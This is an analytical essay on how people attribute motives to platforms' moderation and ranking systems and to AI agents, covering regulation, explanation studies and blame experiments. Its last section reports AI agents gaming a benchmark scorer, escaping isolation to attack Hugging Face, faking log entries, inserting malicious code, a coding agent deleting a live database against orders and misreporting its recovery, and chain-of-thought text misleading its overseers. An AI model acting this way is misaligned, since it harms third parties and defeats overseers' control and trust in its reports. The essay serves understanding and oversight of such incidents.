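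In another of the four cases, the main charge did not hold up. In November 2019, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times the limit it gave his wife, and called it sexist. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. But it criticised the poor customer service and lack of transparency that had left applicants unable to find out the reasons for their limits. The complaint was still useful, mostly because the regulator reported on more than the accusation.

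### Intended and unintended bias at Meta

Palestinian users accused Meta of silencing them when they posted about the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. On the recommendation of its Oversight Board, Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility). The review, which came out in September 2022, is the clearest attempt to separate motive from effect.

BSR found that Meta's conduct had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and their right not to suffer discrimination, but it found no intentional bias. Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It also sent some posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. At one point the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name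 of a mosque in Jerusalem, disappeared from search results because a contractor had copied a term from a US government list that included an armed group with a similar name.

Someone whose post about the mosque had vanished would naturally have suspected censorship. If BSR had investigated only that suspicion, it could have reported that the accusation was false and stopped. Because it also examined the effects of Meta's moderation, it recommended changes such as a Hebrew classifier and better routing of Arabic posts. Meta agreed to carry out 10 of the 21 recommendations in full and 4 in part.

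Once a company has read such a report, however, it is harder to call the effects of its systems unintentional, because the company knows about them and leaving the systems alone becomes a choice. In October 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's software usually had to be 80% certain that a comment was hostile before hiding it, but that Meta had lowered this threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. Meta said it wanted to limit a surge of hateful comments, but its staff had chosen where to lower the threshold and could foresee that the software would hide many more harmless comments there. That is close to the position of Knobe's chairman, and many people would say that Meta hid the harmless comments on purpose.

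### Proving an aim or measuring an effect

Laws differ in how much they require anyone to prove about a company's state of mind.

| What a claimant or regulator must show | Example | What it would mean for the tax post |
|---|---|---|
| The company acted because of a viewpoint | Texas's ban on viewpoint-based moderation | Someone lowered the post for its politics |
| The company knew of a harm and continued | American states' case against Meta over compulsive use | Staff knew that the hide penalty buried political posts |
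| The company was careless | A Los Angeles jury's 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over design | Staff should have tested the penalty and didn't |
| The company broke its word | The FTC's investigation of YouTube | A published policy promised equal treatment |
| The system creates a serious risk | The EU's Digital Services Act | The penalty harms political debate, whatever its purpose |

Claims higher in the table are harder to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled against people who said the Biden administration had pressured platforms into censoring them, without deciding whether it had. According to ICLE, the majority wanted evidence linking particular restrictions to particular officials, and noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate. Jill Hines had the strongest case of the plaintiffs, but Facebook had begun restricting her pages before most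 of its contact with the White House. Officials could therefore have had the aim she suspected without causing the restrictions.

Cases about design can avoid much of the difficulty of proving motive. In August 2026, 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement, subject to court approval, under which Meta would pay about $17 billion and change Instagram and Facebook. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes claims that Meta's features drive compulsive use. The states accused Meta of knowing what those features did, but they did not need to show that it wanted to harm children.

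The Digital Services Act goes furthest in regulating platforms by their effects rather than their motives. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether their services, including ranking and moderation systems, endanger things like elections, public debate or freedom of expression. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A platform that accidentally buried political posts would have the same duty to deal with the problem as one that did it deliberately.

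Laws based on a system's effects rely on the company to write the first assessment, and the company has every reason to describe a risk as small. A difference in outcomes also doesn't show which outcome would be fair. In a case like Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 election, a regulator who insisted on equal numbers of suspensions might be asking for an uneven rule. Effect-based laws don't end arguments about motive either, because people can suspect the regulator instead of the company. When the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American technology platforms and the American people.

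### Access to the data

Part of that fine was for obstructing researchers. The Digital Services Act entitles qualified researchers to study public data on large platforms, and the Commission found that X had put unnecessary barriers in their way. In October 2025, it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also making such access too difficult. Since the end of that month, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data if they need it to study the risks the Act covers.

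American researchers have no general right to platform data. DiResta points out that Congress could have created one by passing the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, and that platforms have meanwhile withdrawn tools researchers relied on. Guinaudeau and his colleagues had to ask readers to donate their TikTok data. It is strange for a government to collect thousands of complaints about hidden suppression without also seeking the access needed to check them.

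The philosopher Étienne Brown thinks platforms are to blame for much of the suspicion. In *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation*, published on the Blog of the APA, he argues that secretly limiting posts wrongs the whole public, because citizens who cannot see whom a platform penalises cannot judge whether it gives political speakers a fair chance. He would let all users see the history of moderation decisions on a post or account, which a platform's safety staff can usually see already. He allows exceptions, such as for an adult who keeps trying to befriend 14-year-olds and could take advantage of a warning.

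Brown's proposal would partly help the user with the tax post. He counts a post as secretly moderated only if the platform limited it for being undesirable, not if its software predicted that few people would like it. If her history showed a penalty, she could compare it with the histories of similar posts from the other side. If it showed nothing, she could stop suspecting the moderators. To find out what the ranking formula had done, she would still depend on researchers with access to many other people's posts.

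## What explanations do to the motives people see

Étienne Brown's proposal to show users a post's moderation history assumes that people are better at judging a platform when they know what it did. An explanation could make people less suspicious or make their suspicions more accurate, and only the second helps oversight.

Suppose a company removes posts by 100 users under a neutral rule and posts by another 100 under a rule written to silence critics, and half of each group suspect a political motive. A soothing notice might reduce the number of suspicious users to 30 in each group. A more informative notice might reduce it to 30 in the first group and raise it to 70 in the second. The soothing notice would bring the company fewer complaints, but those complaints would not help a regulator tell which rule was political. Researchers have mostly measured whether explanations make people satisfied,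 trusting or compliant, and a soothing notice could do well on all three measures.

### Five ways to explain one removal

Suppose the user with the tax post writes a second post that links to a new website that helps people claim a refund under the bill, and the platform removes the second post. The platform could explain the removal in at least five ways. The details in the table are invented.

| What the explanation gives | Example | What she could still suspect |
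|---|---|---|
| The rule applied | The post broke the rule against financial scams. | Staff enforce the rule against one side. |
| How the system works in general | Software scores every post for signs of fraud and removes those above 0.90. | The software treats some subjects more harshly. |
| Which inputs mattered | The post scored 0.93, mainly because of the phrase "claim your refund" and a link to a week-old website. | Someone chose these signs to catch posts like hers. |
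| What would have changed the result | Without the link, the post would have scored 0.71 and stayed up. | The link was a pretext. |
| What the decision was for | The company removes such posts to protect people from fraud. | The company has another aim. |

All five explanations could be true of the same removal. Only the last gives an aim, and that is the company's aim in having the rule, which may differ from the aim of whoever set the threshold at 0.90.

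The explanations also differ in how easily she can check them. She can test the fourth, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, by posting again without the link. If the platform removes the new version too, the explanation was probably false or incomplete. She has no comparable test for the stated purpose, which is what she and the platform disagree about.

Real platforms spread such information over buttons, labels and help pages. *Behind the Feed* (2026) classifies these cues by features such as specificity and the effort needed to reach them, but leaves aside whether they are accurate. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* summarises a study in which researchers ran their own advertisements on Facebook and examined the explanations shown by its "why am I seeing this?" button. These explanations were often incomplete and sometimes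 misleading.

### Explanations that unsettle a theory

In an early experiment, *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) tested different explanations of Facebook's News Feed. They distinguished between explaining how the feed works and explaining why it exists, which gives the motivation behind it without revealing its workings. Every explanation they tried made participants more aware of how the feed worked and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less useful for judging whether the feed's output was correct, or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent.

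Participants found it easier to judge whether the system was biased than whether it was correct, although judging bias often depends on knowing what a correct result would have been. A user who reads that the feed favours posts with many replies may feel able to call it biased, but she still doesn't know whether it ranked her own post correctly.

Explanations can also undermine a theory that seemed to work. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a program called the E-meter, which estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. Participants wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience and watched a dial move. The program added up the scores of individual words from a list of 600. Some participants saw only the dial, while others also saw each word highlighted in a colour that showed its score.

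The title comes from one of the 12 students in the first study. The student had assumed, almost correctly, that the program compared the numbers of positive and negative words, but began to doubt this assumption after seeing the highlighting. Another student, who had thought the program inaccurate and untrustworthy, worked out from the highlighting that it scored "my best friend getting arrested" too positively because of the words "best friend".

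A second study with 41 people found the same pattern. Springer and Whittaker measured how far the program's rating of each text differed from the writer's own. Among people who saw only the dial, the more the ratings differed, the less accurate they thought the program was (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who also saw the highlighting, the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant. In their regression, highlighting lowered perceived accuracy by 1.41 points when the two ratings agreed, but each point of disagreement offset 1.06 points of that loss. By these estimates, highlighting lowered perceived accuracy when the ratings differed by less than about 1.3 points and raised it when they differed by more.

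This result is worrying for oversight because the explanation most reassured the people for whom the program had worked worst. Their reaction was reasonable, because a program that makes an understandable mistake is better than one that seems to respond at random. But a platform could benefit in the same way by showing a user the words that led its software to misjudge her post. She might stop suspecting a plot, which would be good if there was none, but she might also stop complaining about the error.

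The comparison is limited because participants knew how they had felt and could tell when the E-meter was wrong, whereas a user can't look up how many views her post deserved. Participants also had no reason to think the E-meter had a political agenda.

In a companion paper, *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 100 people tried both versions. They expected the highlighted version to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with simple feedback that hides possible errors and giving more detail later. This may make a program easier to learn, but on a platform it would hide the errors from everyone who never asks for the detail. Springer and Whittaker also cite research in which people were more satisfied with a news feed when they had controls that did nothing, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation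 or a setting is genuine.

### Removal notices on Reddit

Some of Reddit's volunteer moderators explain why they removed a post, while others remove it without telling the author. In Jhaver and colleagues' survey of 907 users, 37% did not understand why their post had been removed and 29% expressed frustration. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. Users who got no notice invented folk theories about moderation, which reinforced their negative attitudes.

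The survey cannot show that explanations caused the better attitudes, because communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules. Two larger studies examined users' later behaviour. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used 32 million posts to relate removal explanations to later posts and removals. Explanations seemed to guide users' behaviour. Whether a person or a bot provided them made no significant difference, according to the literature review in *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025). *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) examined 85.5 million posts in two communities and found that users who saw someone else receive an explanation went on to post more than similar users who had not.

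A more recent study did find a difference between people and bots. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million removals from 2021 to 2025. They sorted notices into three groups by the sender's username: bots, moderators' personal accounts, and shared "modteam" accounts that do not reveal which moderator acted. They then estimated how likely each user was to be self-censoring (posting much less than before), resisting (having an unusually large share of later posts removed) or complying (doing neither).

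The average probability of self-censorship was 8.5 percentage points higher after a notice from a modteam, and 7.2 points higher after one from a personal account, than after one from a bot. Compliance was highest after notices from bots. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's notice as the routine application of a rule and a person's as a judgement of them, while an anonymous team makes an appeal seem hopeless. If they are right, the sender's name affects the motive a user sees even when the stated reason is the same.

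However, Zhou and colleagues observed what people posted, not what they believed. Bots also handle different cases from human moderators. More than half of the bots' notices concerned account problems, such as an account that was too new, compared with fewer than a fifth of the notices from personal and modteam accounts. A user can solve that problem by waiting, and has little reason to take it personally. The gap between bots and humans persisted within every category of violation, so the difference in cases is less likely to explain it, but moderators may still deal with the harder cases in each category. "Compliance" is also a loose label, because it covers anyone who keeps posting without further trouble, which would include the people in Mayworm and colleagues' interviews who disguised words to get past the software.

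Longer notices were associated with more resistance, especially when the removed post was harmful or of low quality, while notices that gave causes were associated with less. Zhou and colleagues think a long justification may provoke users by signaling that the matter is serious. Moderators may also write more to people who are already difficult. Most users had no further posts removed, so the differences in resistance concern relatively few people.

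None of these Reddit studies asked users whether they thought the moderators were politically biased. A direct test would borrow a method from Popowski and colleagues, who wrote their own ranking algorithms and so knew the right answer. Researchers could run a small forum with either a neutral moderation rule or one that secretly disfavours one party. They could randomly assign people one of the five explanations, sent by either a bot or a named moderator, then ask them what the removal was for and who wanted it. A good explanation would reduce accusations of bias under the neutral rule and increase them under the biased one.

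### A preference for purposes

People seem to like explanations that mention a purpose. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made short animations of 14 driving situations, seen from above. In one, a blue car slows because a building blocks its view, turns right, and stops for pedestrians. They showed seven of the situations to each of 54 people and asked for four kinds of account: a plain description of what happened, a teleological explanation of what an action was for, a mechanistic explanation of what influenced the car, and a counterfactual explanation of what changes would have made the car act differently.

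A separate group of 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations, which did not include the plain descriptions. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the ratings for how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was into a single measure of quality. The more an explanation seemed to concern the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher its rated quality. This feature predicted quality better than any other the researchers measured, including how much the explanation concerned other road users or the road layout. It also best predicted whether people thought the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

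People also mentioned purpose without being asked about it. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained words that Gyevnar and colleagues took as signs of purpose. That figure may be too high, because their list included "have to" and "need to", which can describe constraints as well as aims.

Gyevnar and colleagues told half of the explainers that the blue car was self-driving and the other half only that it was a car. They found no difference between the two groups in how much their explanations referred to goals and intentions. The Bayes factor was 0.02, which means the ratings were about 50 times more probable if the label made no difference than if it did. But the questions for the raters always called the car self-driving, so the experiment cannot show whether readers accept such explanations equally for a human driver and a machine.

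The evidence that people prefer explanations based on purpose is also weaker than it looks. In the driving experiment, explanations written in response to the teleological prompt scored higher than counterfactual ones, but those written in response to the mechanistic prompt scored just as well. The evidence for a special advantage of purpose is a correlation between two sets of ratings by the same people, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. In addition, 73% of the explanations mixed at least two types. The experiment most clearly shows that people dislike counterfactuals about driving. Earlier studies found that people preferred counterfactuals in simpler cases, such as software that decides whether someone has drunk too much to drive.

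Even with these doubts, the result creates a problem for anyone designing explanations. A company that wants people to be satisfied has reason to write "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian", which also presents the car as someone who wants things. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after a crash a company could use such language to draw attention away from the people who designed the car. A company could also mislead people unintentionally if it chose the wording simply because it had tested well.

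A company can state a purpose without attributing it to the machine. "The system wanted to keep readers safe" and "our policy team set this rule to protect readers from fraud" are both teleological explanations, but only the second tells the user whose purpose it was and whom to ask about it. Gyevnar and colleagues make a similar point about a refused loan, where an applicant may reasonably expect to hear about the bank's financial goals as well as the figures in its model. They did not compare explanations that assigned the same purpose to different parties, so it is unknown whether people would find an explanation that attributes the purpose to the company as satisfying as one that attributes it to the system.

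### Why a machine that gives reasons may look guilty

Many researchers and governments want AI systems to explain their decisions, partly so that people can trace responsibility to whoever built or used the systems. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations may instead make responsibility harder to trace.

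Their argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, in which blaming someone means responding to the reasons they acted on. When a program outputs the explanation that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, it appears to be giving its reasons. People may then think that the program acted intentionally, since ordinary speakers take an intentional act to involve beliefs and desires. They may also think it was capable of deciding better. According to Malle and colleagues' account of blame, either belief can make people blame an agent more. Meanwhile, people overlook the developer, who gave no reasons.

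The argument concerns post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a decision to make an opaque system understandable. Such an explanation may look like a reason without describing how the system reached its decision. A map that highlights the part of an image that mattered most, for example, does not show what the system did with that part. (Readers can misread the reasoning text that some AI models produce in a similar way.)

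Explanations may also shift blame to the person the decision affects. If a bank's automated explanation shows an applicant that more collateral would have secured the loan, she seems to have control over the result, and her next rejection may look like her own fault. But someone with no collateral cannot use this information. Lima and colleagues fear that developers, who choose what an explanation contains, will use explanations to shift blame from themselves to the program or the applicant. They recommend systems that people can understand without an added explanation, tests of how the public interprets explanations, and binding regulation.

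The argument works only if people take an explanation as the program's own. But a notice that reads "you were rejected for lack of experience" could just as well be giving the employer's reason, delivered by software. Experiments can test whether people attribute the reason to the program or to the employer.

### Testing the argument

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and a co-author ran those experiments a year later, in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, with 1,153 Americans in three studies. In the first, a technology company called Systemy uses an AI system to choose software developers, and the system rejects an applicant named Taylor. Participants read that it gave no explanation, that it cited her lack of experience, or that it rejected her because she was a woman. They then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and Systemy each deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

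In the other two studies, a hospital's AI system classifies Taylor as not urgent. She waits eight hours and then either gets medicine or dies. The last study added cases of racial discrimination, including explanations based on race that could be lawful in medicine.

Across the three studies, people blamed an AI that gave an ordinary explanation about as much as one that gave none, contrary to the 2022 argument. The explanation also did not increase blame for the developer or deployer, contrary to the hope that explanations would direct attention to the humans responsible.

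Openly discriminatory explanations increased blame, but mainly for people and organisations. In the hiring study, the type of explanation accounted for 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the company and a statistically insignificant 1% for the AI. The one exception was the second study, where participants blamed an AI that gave a discriminatory explanation slightly more than one that gave an innocent explanation. This effect did not recur in the third study, and the combined estimate for the AI was close to zero. Taylor's death, by contrast, increased blame most for the hospital.

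This gives companies an unhelpful incentive. A developer whose system had an innocent reason gained nothing by disclosing it, since people blamed the developer just as much when the system gave no reason. A developer whose system had a discriminatory reason received more blame once the system revealed it. A company that cares only about blame would therefore do best to explain nothing, or to choose a method that never produces an embarrassing explanation. (The experiments did not test whether people become more suspicious of a company that refuses to explain when others do.)

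People's views on whether a machine could be blamed at all best predicted how much they blamed the AI. The researchers sorted participants' written reasons into categories. People who pointed to the machine's part in the decision blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did, while those who rejected the idea of blaming software blamed it about 1.4 points less. The statistical model explained 44% of the variation in blame for the AI with these categories and about 3% without them.

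That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because participants wrote their reasons to justify the ratings they had just given. One of the categories included answers such as "the system is to blame", so it is unsurprising that this category predicted blame for the system. The researchers also tried to change people's view of the AI directly, by telling some of them that it had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how autonomous people thought the AI was and did not affect blame.

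The results gave little support to the fear that the AI would become a scapegoat. People who emphasised the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more than others did, by about 0.3 points. But participants rated each party separately, and Joo's experiments suggest that the result might have been different if they had divided a fixed total of blame between the parties. Each explanation was also only one sentence long, and an AI agent that justified its choices at length, in the first person, might seem much more like someone who had acted on reasons.

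### Denials

When a platform says that it does not suppress political posts, it is also giving users a partial explanation for their loss of views, by denying one possible motive. Such a denial is easy to make and hard to check, and it can be literally true without answering the complaint. In July 2018, Twitter defined shadowbanning as deliberately making someone's posts undiscoverable to everyone except their author, without the author's knowledge. It said that it did not do this, but that it did rank posts. Many users mean something broader by the word. If Twitter had demoted a user's posts so that only a few followers saw them, her accusation of shadowbanning and the company's denial could both have been true.

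The communication researcher Kelley Cotter calls one effect of such statements "black box gaslighting". Only the platform can see inside its algorithm, so people tend to treat it as the authority on what the algorithm does. In a study of Instagram influencers who complained of shadowbans, Cotter argued that platforms use this authority to make users doubt what they have observed, which also weakens criticism that may be correct. The influencers depended on Instagram for income and watched their figures closely, so their observations should not have been dismissed outright.

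The term "gaslighting" suggests a deliberate attempt to deceive. But a spokesperson could have the same effect by sincerely repeating engineers' answers to a narrower question than users were asking. Users may also be wrong. Anyone who took TikTok's denial in January 2026 as further proof of a cover-up was probably mistaken, because outside data fitted the company's account well.

A denial without evidence should change few minds, since guilty and innocent companies both issue them. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that the platform is suppressing political posts, and expects a denial from 95% of guilty companies and 99% of innocent ones. After the denial, her estimate should be (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99), or about 19%. TikTok's mention of a power failure was more informative because outsiders could check whether posts on other subjects were also affected.

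### What European law entitles people to know

The European Union has gone further than the United States in requiring explanations. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post it considers illegal or against its rules must generally send the user who posted it a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the law or rule the platform relied on, and the ways to appeal. The duty covers demotion as well as removal, so a shadowban for breaking a rule is usually unlawful. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had restricted the visibility of a user, Danny Mekić, without giving him adequate reasons.

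Of the five explanations, the statement gives the rule and some of what mattered in the particular case. It need not say what would have changed the result or what the rule was for. If the first tax post fell in the ranking because readers hid similar posts, the author would get no statement, because the platform had not judged that the post broke a rule. She could read the platform's terms of service, which under Article 27 must give the main factors in its recommendations and the reasons for their relative importance. Those reasons come closer to a purpose than anything in Article 17, but they describe the whole system, not her post.

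Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, which provides some evidence of how well they report those reasons. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies in X's records, and that the platforms only partly followed the database's intended structure. Standard categories make decisions easy to count, but a record with only a broad category, such as "scope of platform service", would give a user very little information about why her post was removed.

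For some automated decisions, EU data protection law requires a more personal explanation. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a complete list of technical steps would be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

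The Court thus approved of counterfactuals, the type of explanation that Gyevnar and colleagues' raters liked least. The two findings are compatible because the Court was concerned with whether a person could understand and challenge a decision, not with how satisfying she found the explanation. People can also ask why a company processes their data, but they may get only a phrase such as "assessing creditworthiness". The right to an explanation applies to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a single post might not qualify, though someone who earned a living from the platform would have a stronger case.

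Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, so it could help Taylor if Systemy were in Europe. It does not generally cover social media feeds. The right was originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on these high-risk systems, including the rules on which systems count as high-risk, until as late as December 2027. The proposal made it less clear when people could rely on Article 86.

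The duty falls on the deployer, so Systemy would have to explain its own decision. If it replied only that the AI had found Taylor unsuitable, it would describe the system's role but leave out most of the decision, including why the company chose to rely on that judgement.

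## Reading the intentions of AI agents, and what oversight can rest on

Unlike the formula that ranked the tax post, an AI agent has a goal and chooses steps toward it, so someone who explains its conduct by what it was trying to do may be right. In Carro and Lagnado's story about an AI that hacks bank accounts after a user asks for quick money, "it was after the money" is true. But people usually claim more than this. They may add that the AI craved power, that it is ruthless, or that nobody else is to blame, and knowing its goal isn't enough to establish any of these claims.

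Two incidents in July 2026 made this a practical problem. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Investigators had to work out what the agents intended from long records of what the agents did and wrote.

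### A test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by what an agent would do if it could have the outcome anyway. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow without water, she would no longer want to water them, so growth is what she intended. More exactly, an agent that takes action *a* intends outcome *o* if there is some other action *b* for which

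EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *o* assured).

EU is expected utility, the sum of the possible results' values to the agent, each multiplied by its probability. Without the assurance, *b* must be worse than *a*, because otherwise *o* would not help explain the choice.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the money is worth 10 to the bank-hacking AI, hacking has a 90% chance of getting it, and the time and risk involved reduce the value of hacking by 2. Hacking is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 2, or 7. The table shows what not hacking is worth if the AI still gets one of the outcomes in the same 90% of cases.

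| Outcome assured without hacking | Value of not hacking | Did the AI intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| The money | 9 | Yes |
| Access to the accounts, from which it can take the money | 9 | Yes, as a means |
| The customers' losses, without the money | 0 | No |

The customers' losses are a side effect. Ward and colleagues give the similar example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys a neighbour's car as well. He knew the car would burn, but he didn't intend it, because he would have set the fire even if the car had been certain to burn anyway. Lawyers call this narrower notion direct intent, and some also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Ordinary speech is looser still, since most of Knobe's participants said that his indifferent chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Many people would say of the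 agent, "It meant to ruin those people", even though that is false by Ward and colleagues' test.

An investigator can ask the same question about the AI's motive. In one version of the story, the AI hacks for money because it concludes that money would increase its influence. If it would stop hacking once it had that influence, the money was only a means. Some agents act for several reasons, none sufficient alone, like a donor who wants to help people, impress friends and pay less tax. Under the full definition, an agent intends a set of outcomes together if guaranteeing all of them would make it stop acting, but guaranteeing only some of them would not.

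Intentions also depend on beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who is driving to murder his uncle and, because he is nervous, runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian turns out to be his uncle, but the man did not kill him intentionally.

Observers can't read an AI system's utilities from a table like the one above, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the test, in which researchers make the outcome happen anyway and see whether the agent changes what it does. In one example, an agent was trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An observer would have said that the agent wanted the coin. But when researchers put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so the coin had not been its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient one.

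The behavioural test is fully reliable only for an agent that responds optimally to every change. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably drew attention to what the text was about. Applied mechanically, though, the test would imply that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user, since it refused once there was nothing to teach. In any experiment of this kind, a change meant to alter one fact can alter others too.

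In what follows, "wanted" has only this behavioural sense and implies no feeling.

### What an agent's words are worth

It would be easier to read the text that many models produce before they answer or act, often called a chain of thought. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of such a text matter. They took solutions to 15 school maths problems by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and deleted one sentence at a time. If the model then wrote something different later, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a marked sentence and how its changed version would begin, and had to pick which of four earlier sentences would cause that change if removed.

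Readers were right 29% of the time, while guessing would have given 25%. Nobody reached 50%, and neither experience with AI nor time spent on a question made a significant difference. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% for Qwen3's. At least half of the readers agreed on an answer to 25 of the questions, and that answer was right for 10 of them (40%, though the abstract says 42%). That sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it shows that agreement among readers did not guarantee that they had understood the text.

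In one example, the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres. The problem also states the distance, so the model could presumably do without the sentence that repeated it. This can mislead readers, and it is also a limitation of the method, because deleting one sentence cannot reveal the influence of a fact that appears twice.

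School maths is also rather different from crime. But the result suggests caution about an agent that writes that it should weigh the harm to real people and then attacks. The text shows that the consideration came up, but not whether it affected the decision.

An agent's later statements are even weaker evidence of its intentions, because it makes them in response to a question. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze, although, according to Digitalis, it had been explicitly told to change nothing without permission. News reports quoted its explanation that it had panicked. Panic is a human and rather sympathetic reason, and a language model asked to explain a disaster tends to produce what a person in that position might say. The agent had also told the user that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it. Its explanation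 of its own state of mind deserves little trust, given that it was wrong about something so easy to check.

In January 2026, news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot on X, had apologised for producing sexualised images of girls. A user had asked it to write an apology. When asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, it wrote that too. The attitude expressed depended on the request, so neither reply was evidence of remorse or defiance. An apology matters partly because it commits someone to put things right, and only the company behind Grok could do that.

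### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in, through one specified weakness. The benchmark's makers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve that way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

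Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mostly wanted information about how the automated scorer worked, although the obvious explanation is that they were stealing answers.

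The most persuasive evidence is what the agents did after they had the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. If they had wanted only the flag, they could have submitted it. Instead they kept attacking for days. This happened to come close to Ward and colleagues' test, because the outcome was available without the attack.

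The agents' messages show the belief behind the attack. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have handed in the flag and passed. An investigator who knew how OpenAI scored the tasks, but not what the agents believed, would have found the attack pointless.

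METR also used AI software to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping their peers. When limited to one primary motive per agent, the software chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want old records to learn about the scorer.

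The labels deserve less weight than the behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, assigned the labels, and METR had no time to check them in detail. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent gave a malicious change an innocent description, the model's summary did not make the deception clear. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests.

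METR has firmer evidence that the agents did not mistake the attack for part of their assignment, though it comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts. Agents often wrote that their actions were unintended, and METR saw none that decided they were allowed. One agent refused to take part, and another continued but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

None of this shows where the agents' aims came from. Agents assigned one another tasks, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. In their reasoning text, they described this as altruism. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so their apparent loyalty may be a habit that OpenAI taught them. METR did not investigate the training.

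### Replaying an attack with the facts changed

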